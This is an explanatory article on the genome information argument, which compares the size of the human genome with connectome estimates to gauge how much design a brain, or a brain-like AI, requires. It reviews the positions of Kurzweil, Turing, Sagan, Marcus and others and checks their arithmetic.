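# The genome information argument about how much design a brain requires

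## The sizes of the genome and the brain, and how a design is measured in bytes

The genome information argument is an attempt to estimate how much design goes into a brain, and so how much would have to go into a machine with similar abilities. It is based on the difference in size between the genome and a description of the brain's wiring. The human genome, the complete DNA sequence in one human set of chromosomes, holds less than a gigabyte of data. A full list of the connections between the nerve cells of one human brain, called a connectome, would fill more than a hundred thousand gigabytes. Yet every human brain grows from a fertilised egg that contains the genome but no list of connections.

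For artificial intelligence, the mismatch raises the question of how much people must write down before a machine can learn the rest. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that because the genome is small, the brain's inborn design takes up tens of megabytes at most. This design is the structure a brain has before it learns from experience, including its ability to learn. On this view, software with comparable abilities need not be immensely complex either. Biologists such as PZ Myers answered that development and experience produce a brain, and that the length of a genome does not measure the result. People in this debate often call several different quantities "information" without distinguishing them.

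### The software objection

Around 2000, the speed of computing at a given cost was doubling about every year and a half, and some forecasters expected machines to match the brain's raw processing power within a few decades. The software objection accepts that forecast but holds that fast computers will not bring human-level AI, because the necessary software is too complex to write. Kurzweil offered the genome argument as a reply to this objection. He summarized the objection fairly in *The Singularity*, a talk on the website Edge, saying that without knowledge of the brain's methods, "you just have an extremely fast calculator".

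The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made this complaint at length in *One Half a Manifesto*, an Edge essay from 2000. He wrote that software was not getting much better as chips got faster, and in some ways was getting slower and more bloated. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching. His new one was far faster in every respect but took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts fit together badly, and they fail where a more tolerant system would keep working. Lanier left open whether human error explains all these problems or whether they are intrinsic to software.

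In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) called this "the hardware versus software challenge" and agreed that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He answered that the brain already has the abilities in question, and that its initial design comes from the genome, which he described as "a program that is not extreme in its complexity".

### The genome in bytes

A DNA molecule has the shape of a twisted ladder. Each rung joins two chemical bases, and since the base A pairs only with T, and C only with G, a rung can take one of four forms: A–T, T–A, C–G or G–C. Geneticists call each rung a base pair. Two bits (binary digits) are enough to tell four possibilities apart, so a base pair holds at most two bits, and four base pairs fill one byte. Pritchard (2023), in *A genome owner's starter pack*, an introduction to human genetics, gives the length of the human genome as about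 3.1 billion base pairs. The raw size follows:

3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes.

Most other figures that people cite are this one, rounded or doubled. Pritchard's figure of 1.5 gigabytes includes both of a cell's nearly identical sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Kurzweil used 800 million bytes in 2001.

Some of this sequence consists of genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, with three base pairs for each of the protein's building blocks. Humans have about 20,000 genes. Other stretches regulate the genes by affecting which proteins a cell makes and in what amounts. Regulation is the main reason a liver cell and a nerve cell differ, since both carry essentially the same genome. Neither the genes nor the regulatory stretches resemble a wiring diagram.

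### The connectome in bytes

Nerve cells, or neurons, pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but that figure is less certain than its wide use suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a study of four male brains, compares it with a later study of five female brains, and concludes that the data support averages from 61 to 99 billion. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has 12 to 16 billion of these neurons, according to the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Synapses are far more numerous. A single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, can form around 30,000, according to the review *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*.

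One can list the brain's connections by numbering every neuron and writing down, for each synapse, the number of the neuron it leads to. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated the length of this list for the whole brain. With 10^11 neurons, each number takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. At a thousand synapses per neuron there are 10^14 connections, so the list takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits. Zador described the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small to hold it. The list is in fact about 600,000 times the genome's 6.2 billion bits, which is slightly less than six orders of magnitude. Goriely's doubts about the neuron count hardly affect the length of each entry, because going from 61 to 99 billion neurons adds less than one bit.

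*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates a minimum of about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, for the cortex alone, which has about 10^10 neurons. With that many neurons, each entry in a list of connections takes 33 bits, so about three thousand connections per neuron are enough to reach the total. The paper puts the gap between this minimum and the genome at five to six orders of magnitude, but it rounds the genome down to 10^9 bits. The minimum is about 160,000 times the genome's full 6.2 billion bits.

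Other ways of listing give very different totals. *Lost in translation* cites a common estimate of 10^14 bits for the brain before birth, which assumes one bit per synapse, a figure the paper calls implausibly low. At the other extreme, *Cellular computation and cognition* considers a table with a yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of cortical neurons, nearly all of them "no".

| What the list contains | Bits | Bytes | Multiple of the raw genome |
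|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per synapse, brain before birth (*Lost in translation*) | 10^14 | 12.5 terabytes | 16,000 |
| Connections within the cortex (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 10^15 | 125 terabytes | 160,000 |
| Target of each connection, whole brain (Zador) | 3.7 × 10^15 | 460 terabytes | 600,000 |
| Every possible pair of cortical neurons (*Cellular computation and cognition*) | 10^20 | 12.5 million terabytes | 16 billion |

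The choice of format alone can thus move the answer by a factor of 100,000 or more, but on none of these counts does the list come anywhere near fitting in the genome. A piece of real tissue gives a sense of the scale. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes a reconstruction of a fragment of human cortex half the size of a grain of rice, with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. At Zador's 37 bits apiece, those synapses would take up roughly 690 megabytes, most of the room in a genome. (The microscope images of the fragment occupy 1.4 million gigabytes, but that is the size of the pictures and has little to do with the wiring.)

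A small animal's genome can be large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete 302-by-302 table needs only about 90,000 bits. Its genome, at 100 million base pairs, could hold about two thousand copies of that table.

### Description length

The figures in the table are the lengths of lists, and a list is only one way to describe something. Computer scientists have a measure that does not depend on any one format. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2012), in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method*, write it as

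K_T(s) = min { |p| : T(p) = s },

where s is the object written as a string of symbols, T is the machine, p is a program that makes T print s, and |p| is the program's length in bits.

The string 010101…, in which "01" repeats a million times, is two million characters long. The 19-character Python instruction print("01"*1000000) produces it. A string ten times longer would need an instruction one character longer.

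If two million coin tosses are written as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce them. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a counting argument for this that covers strings of any length. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings (the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits). Since each program yields at most one output, at least one three-bit string has no program shorter than itself. The same holds at every length, and fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

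The measure depends on the machine. Nineteen characters are enough only where a Python interpreter is already running. On a bare processor, the program would have to include the interpreter too. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) states the standard result that the answers for all reasonable programming languages agree up to an additive constant. This constant is negligible for very long strings but can outweigh everything else for short ones, and Zenil and colleagues warn that the theorem sets no limit on its size. A genome runs on a living cell, which is much more elaborate than a Python interpreter.

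No program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string, but lossless compression gives an upper bound. It rewrites data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. The compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the data, so the shortest description cannot be longer than the two combined.

A plain list of connections is also an upper bound. Shuvaev and colleagues describe a network in which every cell follows the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors". Listing those connections for a grid of a billion cells would take about 15 gigabytes, but the rule fits on one line. Zador uses the same example and adds that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting.

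### Four sizes of a genome

"The information in the genome" can mean at least four things, and an argument that begins with one of them may end with another.

The human genome's raw size, the 775 megabytes calculated above, is the most information the sequence can carry, but it is a poor guide to how complex an animal is. The axolotl, a salamander, has about as many genes as a human but 32 billion base pairs, ten times the human number.

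The compressed size is the number of bytes left after lossless compression, which takes advantage of repetition. The human genome is full of repetition. For example, one sequence of about 300 base pairs, called Alu, occurs roughly a million times. How well a sequence compresses doesn't depend on whether it does anything. A useless stretch of DNA that mutation has scrambled will barely compress, while a vital stretch that occurs twice will compress well.

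Biologists call the share of the genome whose sequence matters enough to the organism for natural selection to preserve it the functional fraction. It is about a tenth by Pritchard's rough figures. A file compressor can't identify this part, because that takes evidence about living things and their evolution. Compressing the functional part gives a smaller size than compressing the whole genome or removing the nonfunctional part alone.

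The same 775 megabytes also carry information for the liver, the skeleton and the immune system, and *Lost in translation* calls it implausible that every position affects how the brain operates. The part that concerns the brain is hard to separate from the rest, because a neuron also has to do what any cell does, such as make proteins and stay alive. An estimate of the brain's design down to its chemistry must include the genes for those tasks, but an estimate that covers only the principles by which the brain processes information can leave them out and will be smaller.

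### The newborn brain and the adult brain

The brain's size in bytes also depends on whether "the brain" means the organ at birth or decades later. In Kurzweil's 2001 account, the genome specifies an initial design, with considerable randomness in the wiring, and the connections then reorganise themselves as the person experiences the world. A list of a newborn's connections would therefore include many chance details that are not part of the design, and a list of an adult's would also include the effects of a lifetime of learning.

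A single ability often combines inborn and learned structure. Zador's example is the hippocampus, a brain region where certain cells become active when an animal is in a particular place and together form a map. Young rats form such a map the first time they explore open ground outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps is inborn. But the rat learns which cell stands for which place, and this changes when it enters a new environment. Similarly, human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose they are.

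Learning can also add more information than the genome holds. *Cellular computation and cognition* supposes that each of 10^10 cortical neurons can still make or drop a connection with each of just ten others in adulthood. These connections alone could store 10^11 bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, about sixteen times the raw size of the genome.

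## Early arguments from small genomes, 1950 to 2004

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a mind from a short inborn design and a long education. Nobody yet knew the size of the genome. The paper introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine answers written questions and tries to pass for a human. Turing expected engineers to supply good enough hardware and thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". The software objection raised the same difficulty fifty years later.

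In 1950, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing leaned towards the lower figure and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind opponent. This figure, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, was a guess that covered an adult mind and everything it had learned. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could write 10^9 bits in fifty years if they discarded nothing (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10^9).

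Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then teaching it. An adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and programmers would have to write only the state at birth. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little that people could easily program something like it. The teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

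Turing thought nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so experimenters would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. He likened this search to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the search to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

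Kurzweil's argument depends on the same match between inherited material and a machine's starting structure, but Turing did not estimate the size of either. The structure of DNA was still unknown, and Turing only hoped that a child's brain has little mechanism. He also left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible, as the developers of modern learning programs mostly do, or to give it a complete system of logic from the start. He did not think rewards and punishments would be enough to teach it, since each one conveys very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. He therefore thought the machine would also need to take instructions in some language. Turing had taught one simple child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment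 a success.

### Sagan and Changeux on genes and synapses

By the 1970s, biologists knew roughly how much DNA a human cell contains and could compare it with the brain. In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), the astronomer Carl Sagan multiplied five billion base pairs by four bits each and got 20 billion bits. A base pair carries only two bits, and the genome is shorter than he assumed, so his total is about three times too high. He concluded that if human survival requires more than some tens of billions of bits, "extragenetic systems" must supply the rest, because genes evolve too slowly to supply it.

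Sagan thought that an early reptile of the Carboniferous period, roughly 300 million years ago, was the first organism with more information in its brain than in its genes. His comparison counts all the information in the brain, including memories, not only its inborn design.

In 1973, the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and his colleagues published a theory, which they called selective stabilisation, of how a brain could acquire so many specific connections if its genes do not list them. Changeux later explained in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions* that the environment shapes a growing network by stabilising some of its synapses. Molecules on the surfaces of cells help to guide each nerve fibre to its target, where the fibre branches and makes more connections than the adult brain will keep. Electrical activity preserves some of these connections,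 and the others disappear.

Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory and the Second Darwinian Revolution* quotes a passage from *Neuronal Man* in which Changeux wrote that each cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses, which form in waves from birth to puberty. "To learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus," he wrote.

A rough calculation shows how much less information the genome could need if it specified only a procedure for making too many connections and removing the less useful ones. Suppose a neuron makes 20,000 synapses and keeps half of them. Recording which ones survive takes one bit per synapse, or about 20,000 bits. For 10^10 cortical neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^14 bits, more than 30,000 times the raw size of the genome.

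Activity is broader than experience, however. Neurons also fire spontaneously, without any signal from the senses, and Changeux's theory includes this firing. Some of the selection can therefore happen before an animal has seen or heard anything.

### The gene count of 2001

Sagan had counted bits, but the public argument after the human genome was sequenced was mostly about the number of genes. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, one of its goals was to locate an estimated 100,000 genes. According to *Open questions* (Salzberg, 2018), estimates published during the 1990s usually fell between 50,000 and 100,000. The number was still so uncertain in 2000 that the geneticist Ian Dunham called a review of the estimates *The Gene Guessing Game*.

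In February 2001, two teams published draft sequences of the human genome. One reported 31,000 protein-coding genes. The other reported 26,588, plus about 12,000 more that *CHESS* notes had weak evidence. The New York Times (2001) compared the result with the counts for two much simpler animals, a roundworm with 19,098 genes and a fruit fly with 13,601. A small mustard plant has 25,000. Francis Collins, who led the public project, called the result "a 'knock you over with a feather' kind of result" in the Los Angeles Times article *Humans Need Fewer Genes Than Thought to Survive*. He said that human complexity must come from some other source.

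The estimated number of human genes kept falling, reaching 24,000 in 2004, and has since settled near 20,000. However, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, found that the three main catalogues agree on only 19,268 genes and that up to 3,000 entries may be mistaken.

Some commentators took the low gene count as a victory for nurture over nature, although it did not change the size of the genome. Robin McKie, science editor of the London *Observer*, wrote that the finding showed environmental influences to be "vastly more powerful" in shaping how people act. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould hoped it would end the habit of looking for a gene "for" each human trait.

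The biologist Ursula Goodenough (2001), in *Genomes, Gould, and Emergence*, quoted both men and disputed the inference that genes matter less if there are fewer of them. She argued that a newborn's brain has trillions of connections, which neither 30,000 nor 100,000 genes could specify one by one. The arithmetic supports her. The revision cut the estimated number of genes to about a third, while a brain with 10^14 synapses has more than three billion for each of 30,000 genes. If that mismatch proves that experience wires the brain, the old estimate of 100,000 would have proved it just as well.

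### Ehrlich's gene shortage

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *Human Natures* (2000) that humans have a "gene shortage", meaning too few genes to govern behaviour as complicated and changeable as ours. A review in the Socialist Standard noted that he had assumed the old estimate of 100,000 genes and that the new count, less than half as large, strengthened his case.

Ehrlich repeated the argument after the count with his colleague Marcus Feldman. In *Genes and Cultures*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) wrote that humans have only three times as many genes as fruit flies, and that many of ours seem to be duplicates of theirs. They found it hard to credit a few additional genes with everything else people do, such as marrying, composing sonatas and building hydrogen bombs. Their main target was the claim that genetic differences explain much of why people behave differently from one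 another. They accepted that genes build "a basic brain with an enormous capacity for learning", which is compatible with a good deal of inborn design.

Ehrlich and Feldman also considered the obvious reply that a handful of genes might control millions of behaviours, since a handful can control the body's basic plan. They compared this to a mountain stream that reaches a plain and spreads into a delta with many branches. They granted that genes might work this way in theory, but thought that human behaviour would then be very stereotyped. Changing the stream's flow alters the whole delta, so throwing rocks into a single branch is a better way to move it. In the analogy, throwing rocks means changing the environment.

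Biology partly supports the analogy. When genes are few, most of them must take part in more than one process, which geneticists call pleiotropy. A mutation that improves one process may damage another, so natural selection may eliminate it. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution could adjust each human preference separately. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that genes can build an elaborate brain, since in the analogy the stream does produce the delta.

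### Genes as conditional instructions

The psychologist Gary Marcus took up that second question in *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?* (2002), borrowing the biologist Richard Dawkins's comparison that DNA is more like a recipe than a blueprint. It contains instructions for assembling an embryo, not a picture of the finished animal. In *The Birth of the Mind* (2004), Marcus described each gene as an IF-THEN rule. The THEN is the recipe for a protein, and the IF is the set of conditions, written in the regulatory DNA, under which a cell makes it. Some proteins switch other genes on or off, so one instruction can start a long chain of others.

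Goodenough gives an example of how the conditions combine. Two regulatory proteins can attach to the DNA beside a gene. Protein 1 switches the gene on, and protein 2 blocks protein 1. This gives the rule "IF protein 1 is active and protein 2 is not, THEN make this gene's product." A third kind of cell also contains an enzyme that weakens protein 2.

| Cell type | Protein 1 | Protein 2 | The gene |
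|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | absent | on |
| B | present | present | off |
| C | present | present but weakened | partly on |

If an embryo has more of the weakening enzyme at the head end than at the tail, the gene will be on in the head, partly on in the middle and off in the tail. Its product can then control other genes in each of these places.

Marcus wrote that the brain may have as many as 10,000 kinds of neuron. Fourteen regulatory proteins, each either present or absent, can form 2^14 = 16,384 combinations, enough to give each kind its own. A table of which kinds should connect to which would then need 10,000 × 10,000 yes-or-no entries, or 12.5 megabytes. Its size would not depend on how many cells of each kind the brain grew. The table would not specify which individual cells connect, so chance or neural activity would have to determine that.

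An organism can also reuse a whole chain of instructions. A gene called pax-6 sets off a cascade of about 2,500 genes that builds an eye. When the Swiss biologist Walter Gehring activated it in a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. The antenna's cells already contained the instructions for making an eye, and Gehring only had to start them.

Combining genes does not increase the amount of information in the genome, though some of the language of the time suggested that it did. Marcus wrote that the effect of adding a gene may be "not linear, but exponential". In *What If There Are Only 30,000 Human Genes?*, Claverie calculated that if every gene is either on or off, N genes have 2^N possible states. Humans, with 30,000 genes, then have 2^10,000 times as many states as a worm with 20,000, a number with about three thousand digits. Claverie warned that genes do not switch independently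 and that many of the states would be lethal, so the true exponents would be ten or a hundred times smaller. Even without those corrections, 2^30,000 is the number of states the human genome could produce, and recording any one of them takes only 30,000 bits.

But Claverie then wrote that if each of 30,000 genes interacts directly with four or five others, the human genome is not much more complex than a modern jet airliner, which has over 200,000 different parts.

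### Inborn structure and learning

According to Simpatico's review of *The Birth of the Mind*, Marcus set out to answer two arguments: Ehrlich's gene shortage, and the claim that a young brain is too flexible for genes to matter much. A child who loses the left half of the brain may still recover the ability to speak. Marcus replied that the body builds the eye and the circulatory system, which are also intricate, without outside instruction, and that the same methods could build the first version of the brain. This shows that a small genome is no obstacle to a detailed inborn structure, but whether a particular ability is inborn still has to be tested.

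The ecologist Stephen Emlen studied how indigo buntings learn to find their way by the stars. As Marcus relates, Emlen raised three groups in a planetarium. Birds that never saw stars later headed in random directions. Those that saw a normal sky oriented normally. A third group saw a sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, and later behaved as if Betelgeuse marked north. The buntings had learned where north was by an inborn method, finding the point around which the sky turns. The genome has to provide for this method, but not for a map of the stars.

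Ehrlich could attribute the bunting's knowledge of north to its environment, while Marcus could attribute its method of learning north to its genes. They drew opposite lessons from the gene count partly because Ehrlich was asking what people do as adults and Marcus was asking what the brain can do before it learns. Neither used the count to estimate how long a description of the inborn part would be, although Marcus came close. He noted that the whole genome would fit on one CD-ROM and called it a "terrifically efficient" description of how to build something complex. Kurzweil took the same small size as evidence that the design itself was fairly simple.

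## Kurzweil's argument and its changing figures, 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil drew his conclusion in 2001, three years before Marcus's book, in a reply to Lanier on Edge. He wrote that the genome, once its redundancies are removed, holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and asked how a brain with 100 trillion connections could come from so little. He answered that the genome specifies processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves. He repeated the argument in books and talks over the next eleven years, changing the figures several times but keeping nearly the same steps.

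### The steps of the argument

Put together from these texts, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The genome contains the brain's initial design. The molecules that read the genome add too little information to change the order of magnitude.
2. The genome is about 800 million bytes long, but it is so repetitive that tens of millions of bytes are enough to describe it.
3. About half of that description concerns the brain.
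4. An adult brain contains far more information than this, but the rest comes from repetition, chance and learning, so it does not have to be in the design.
5. People already write and manage software of this size.

Kurzweil concludes that the brain's inborn design is no more complex than things engineers can already handle, and that its complexity therefore does not prevent them from understanding it and building software with comparable abilities.

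Kurzweil treated the first premise as a strict limit. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he wrote that the brain "cannot contain more design information than the genome". He estimated that specifying every connection separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also considered what the rest of the cell contributes, listing the proteins that control genes, the enzymes, and the ribosomes, which assemble proteins. He stated that these leave the order of magnitude unchanged, citing only Wikipedia's article on epigenetics in an endnote.

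Kurzweil (2007) illustrated the fourth premise with the Mandelbrot set in a lecture published by a Terasem journal. The set is a picture with endlessly intricate edges, generated by the rule z → z² + c. To decide whether a point c belongs to the set, a program starts with z = 0, applies the rule repeatedly, and checks whether z stays small or grows without limit. The picture can fill billions of bytes, but Kurzweil called its design "six letters long". A working program also needs a loop and code to draw the result, but it is still very short.

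The Mandelbrot comparison suits the growth of a brain better than learning. A short program produces every detail of the Mandelbrot picture, so the picture's description length is also short. But chance and experience add details to an adult brain that almost certainly no program as short as the genome could reproduce. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the brain's processes "increase the amount of information represented". That increase has to come from outside the genome, and in his 2002 Edge talk, *The Intelligent Universe*, he again attributed it to random wiring and learning.

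Kurzweil's estimates of how much more information the adult brain holds than the genome varied widely. In 2001 he thought that the brain's connections alone hold a million times as much. By 2005 he estimated that the whole adult brain holds 10^18 bits, about a billion times as much as the compressed genome. In a blog post quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called the brain at least 100 million times simpler than it appears. These differences don't affect his argument, because the ratios depend on how much an adult brain contains and not on how long its design is.

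### Estimates of the compressed genome

Kurzweil nearly always gave 800 million bytes as the raw size of the genome. The 2007 lecture gives "a hundred billion bytes", and *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion in the magazine Partisan Review, gives eight hundred billion. These look like slips, because both sources equate their figures with six billion bits, which is less than one billion bytes.

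The compressed size changed much more. The 2010 figures below come from a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, as reported in Ganapati's Wired article *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*.

| Year | Where Kurzweil gave the figure | Genome after compression | Part for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Edge, reply to Lanier | 23 million bytes | not separated |
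| 2002 | *The Intelligent Universe* | 23 million bytes | all of it |
| 2002 | *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* | 12 million bytes | all of it |
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | 30 to 100 million bytes | slightly more than half |
| 2007 | Terasem lecture | 50 to 100 million bytes | not separated |
| 2010 | Singularity Summit talk (Ganapati) | 50 million bytes | 25 million bytes |
| 2012 | *How to Create a Mind* | 50 million bytes | about 25 million bytes |

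In 2002 Kurzweil said that routine data compression shrinks the genome by about 30 to 1. That would leave 27 million bytes; a size of 23 million bytes would require a ratio of 35 to 1. In *The Singularity Is Near* he used a lower ratio and gave two derivations in an endnote.

Kurzweil's first derivation starts from the whole genome, which he put at 800 million bytes. He cited a 2001 paper by Hisahiko Sato and colleagues as evidence that standard methods can reduce genetic data by 90 percent, which is far more than general-purpose compressors achieve on human DNA. This brought the figure down to 80 million bytes. He then noted that more than 98 percent of the genome does not code for proteins, and supposed that a shorter program could do the same work as this part. He admitted that nobody could yet estimate this further reduction reliably, and settled on a range of 30 to 100 million bytes.

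Compression alone therefore accounts for only the upper part of that range. Yet in *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil cited the earlier book as showing that lossless compression leaves about 50 million bytes. In the endnote, compression reduces the total only to 80 million bytes, and any lower figure depends on the hypothetical shorter program.

The second derivation starts from the genes:

- 26,000 genes of 3,000 base pairs each make 78 million base pairs, or about 20 million bytes.
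- Three base pairs can form 64 different "words", but these have only 21 meanings: twenty protein building blocks and a stop signal. Telling 64 words apart takes 6 bits, while 21 meanings take log2(21), or about 4.4 bits. This reduces the total to about 15 million bytes.
- Ordinary compression probably brings it below 12 million.
- The DNA that regulates the genes adds about as much again, for a total of 24 million bytes.

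The first of these steps is generous, because if less than 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins, the coding part has at most about 60 million base pairs. But the last step, which supplies half the total, is only an assumption. If a tenth of the genome is functional, as Pritchard roughly estimates, the functional DNA outside the coding part is at least four times as long as the coding part.

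### A million lines of code

The 2010 talk contains the best-known version of the argument, and it was press coverage of this talk that led PZ Myers to attack it. As Ganapati reported it, the calculation runs:

- 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits
- 6 billion bits = about 800 million bytes
- 800 million bytes, compressed = about 50 million bytes
- half of 50 million bytes = 25 million bytes for the brain
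- 25 million bytes = a million lines of code

Six billion bits is exactly 750 million bytes. The rounding makes the genome slightly larger, so it does not help Kurzweil's case. The next step compresses the genome 16 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in the 2005 endnote, so it must include some of the hypothetical simplification.

Kurzweil attributed half of the genome's information to the brain without deriving that figure. In 2012 he added that much of the 25 million bytes concerns what neurons need as living cells rather than how they process information.

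The conversion to lines of code assumes 25 bytes, usually 25 characters, per line. However, it treats 25 million compressed bytes as if they were uncompressed program text. Program text is also repetitive, and if it could be compressed to a quarter of its length, 25 million compressed bytes would correspond to four million lines rather than one million. The comparison with Microsoft Word has the same flaw, because it uses the compressed size of the genome and the uncompressed size of the program.

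None of this changes the answer much. Even if the genome could not be compressed at all and every base pair concerned the brain, its 775 million bytes would make 31 million lines of 25 characters. That is a huge program, but large operating systems also have tens of millions of lines. Kurzweil's own figure is far smaller, at 25 million bytes. Sixty people working at Turing's rate of a thousand bits a day could write that much in about nine years, provided they already knew what to write.

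Terry Sejnowski, who heads the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, told Ganapati he agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain.

### Repeated modules

Kurzweil also made an argument that does not depend on genome size. If a region of the brain consists of one small circuit copied many times, its design can be short however large the region is. The design has to describe the circuit once, state how the copies may vary, and give their number, which takes only 34 bits even for ten billion copies.

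Kurzweil's main example was the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He said in the 2007 lecture that it has a module made of four types of neuron, which repeats ten billion times with random variation within set limits. He also said that a few genes control this and that the design takes a few tens of thousands of bytes, but he did not show how he arrived at that figure.

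In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described a simulation of the cerebellum by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues at the University of Texas. It had more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. A computer connected them using rules that left some of the wiring to chance. The researchers gave the simulation a standard learning task. In this task, people repeatedly hear a tone together with a puff of air to the eye, and after one or two hundred trials they learn to close the eye at the tone alone. If the tone then keeps coming without the puff, they stop closing the eye.

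After the researchers adjusted various parameters, the simulation learned and unlearned the response in much the same way. Removing parts of the network had effects like those of damage to the cerebellum in rabbits. So for one simple kind of learning in this circuit, a set of wiring rules can replace a list of connections. The experiment did not measure how many bytes the genome needs for its own version of the rules.

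The count of ten billion modules cannot be right. Most of the cerebellum's output comes from large neurons called Purkinje cells, and by Kurzweil's figure each receives about 200,000 connections. Ten billion modules with one Purkinje cell each would need 2 × 10^15 connections, twenty times his total for the whole brain. Anatomists estimate that there are tens of millions of Purkinje cells.

This error weakens the argument only slightly. Specifying thirty million copies instead of ten billion takes eight or nine fewer bits. Each module does become larger, with over two thousand neurons, because the cerebellum's roughly 70 billion neurons are divided among fewer modules. But nearly all of these neurons are granule cells, a single small type, so the larger module need not take many more bytes to describe.

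In 2010, Kurzweil said that the cortex has a more complicated module that repeats about a billion times. By his interview in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he had reduced the number to 300 million, with roughly 100 neurons in each. A billion modules of that size would need 100 billion neurons, more than the usual estimate for the entire brain. Even 300 million would need 30 billion, about twice as many as the cortex has. Its 12 to 16 billion neurons are enough for 120 to 160 million modules.

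Whether the copies are really alike matters more than how many there are. Kurzweil said in the interview that "neocortex is neocortex", meaning that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, runs the same algorithm everywhere. He acknowledged that much of neuroscience assumes otherwise. But a decade earlier, in 2001, he had expected the study of the brain to involve hundreds of regions with different methods, and in *The Intelligent Universe* he called it a mistake to think that the brain has only a few simple ideas.

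If the cortex is as uniform as he later believed, its design could be much shorter than 25 million bytes. If not, this second argument fails for the cortex, but the limit set by the genome still applies.

### A limit on complexity, not a method

Kurzweil used the genome's size only to estimate how complicated the brain's design could be. He expected to learn the design itself by studying brains, and did not propose to build a mind by decoding the genome. In the 2001 reply he rejected two other methods. One was to enter human knowledge link by link, as the developers of the Cyc project were doing with common sense. The other was to set up a huge simulation of evolution and wait for intelligence to appear. He agreed with Lanier that such a simulation would get stuck on mediocre solutions.

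Kurzweil wanted researchers to scan the brain, work out what each region does, and write software that does the same. His favourite example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had built a model of about fifteen regions involved in hearing. The software reproduces the changes each region makes to the signal, without copying individual neurons, and can pick out one speaker from background noise. Kurzweil reported that it performed much like human listeners on hearing tests.

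This plan assumes that engineers can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. Kurzweil defended the assumption by comparing the brain with a computer. The physics of a single transistor is complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers. Similarly, he expected the design of a brain region to be simpler than the design of a neuron. He also thought that most of the brain's part of the genome describes the different types of neuron, and that relatively little of it describes the wiring. If the chemistry turns out to matter for thinking, engineers would have to reproduce more of the 25 million bytes, but at most all of them.

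The biologist Michael Denton had objected that nobody can predict the form of an organism from its genes, or even the shape of a single protein. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called this "essentially correct" but answered that recreating the brain's processes does not require predicting how proteins fold, because researchers can model the working brain directly.

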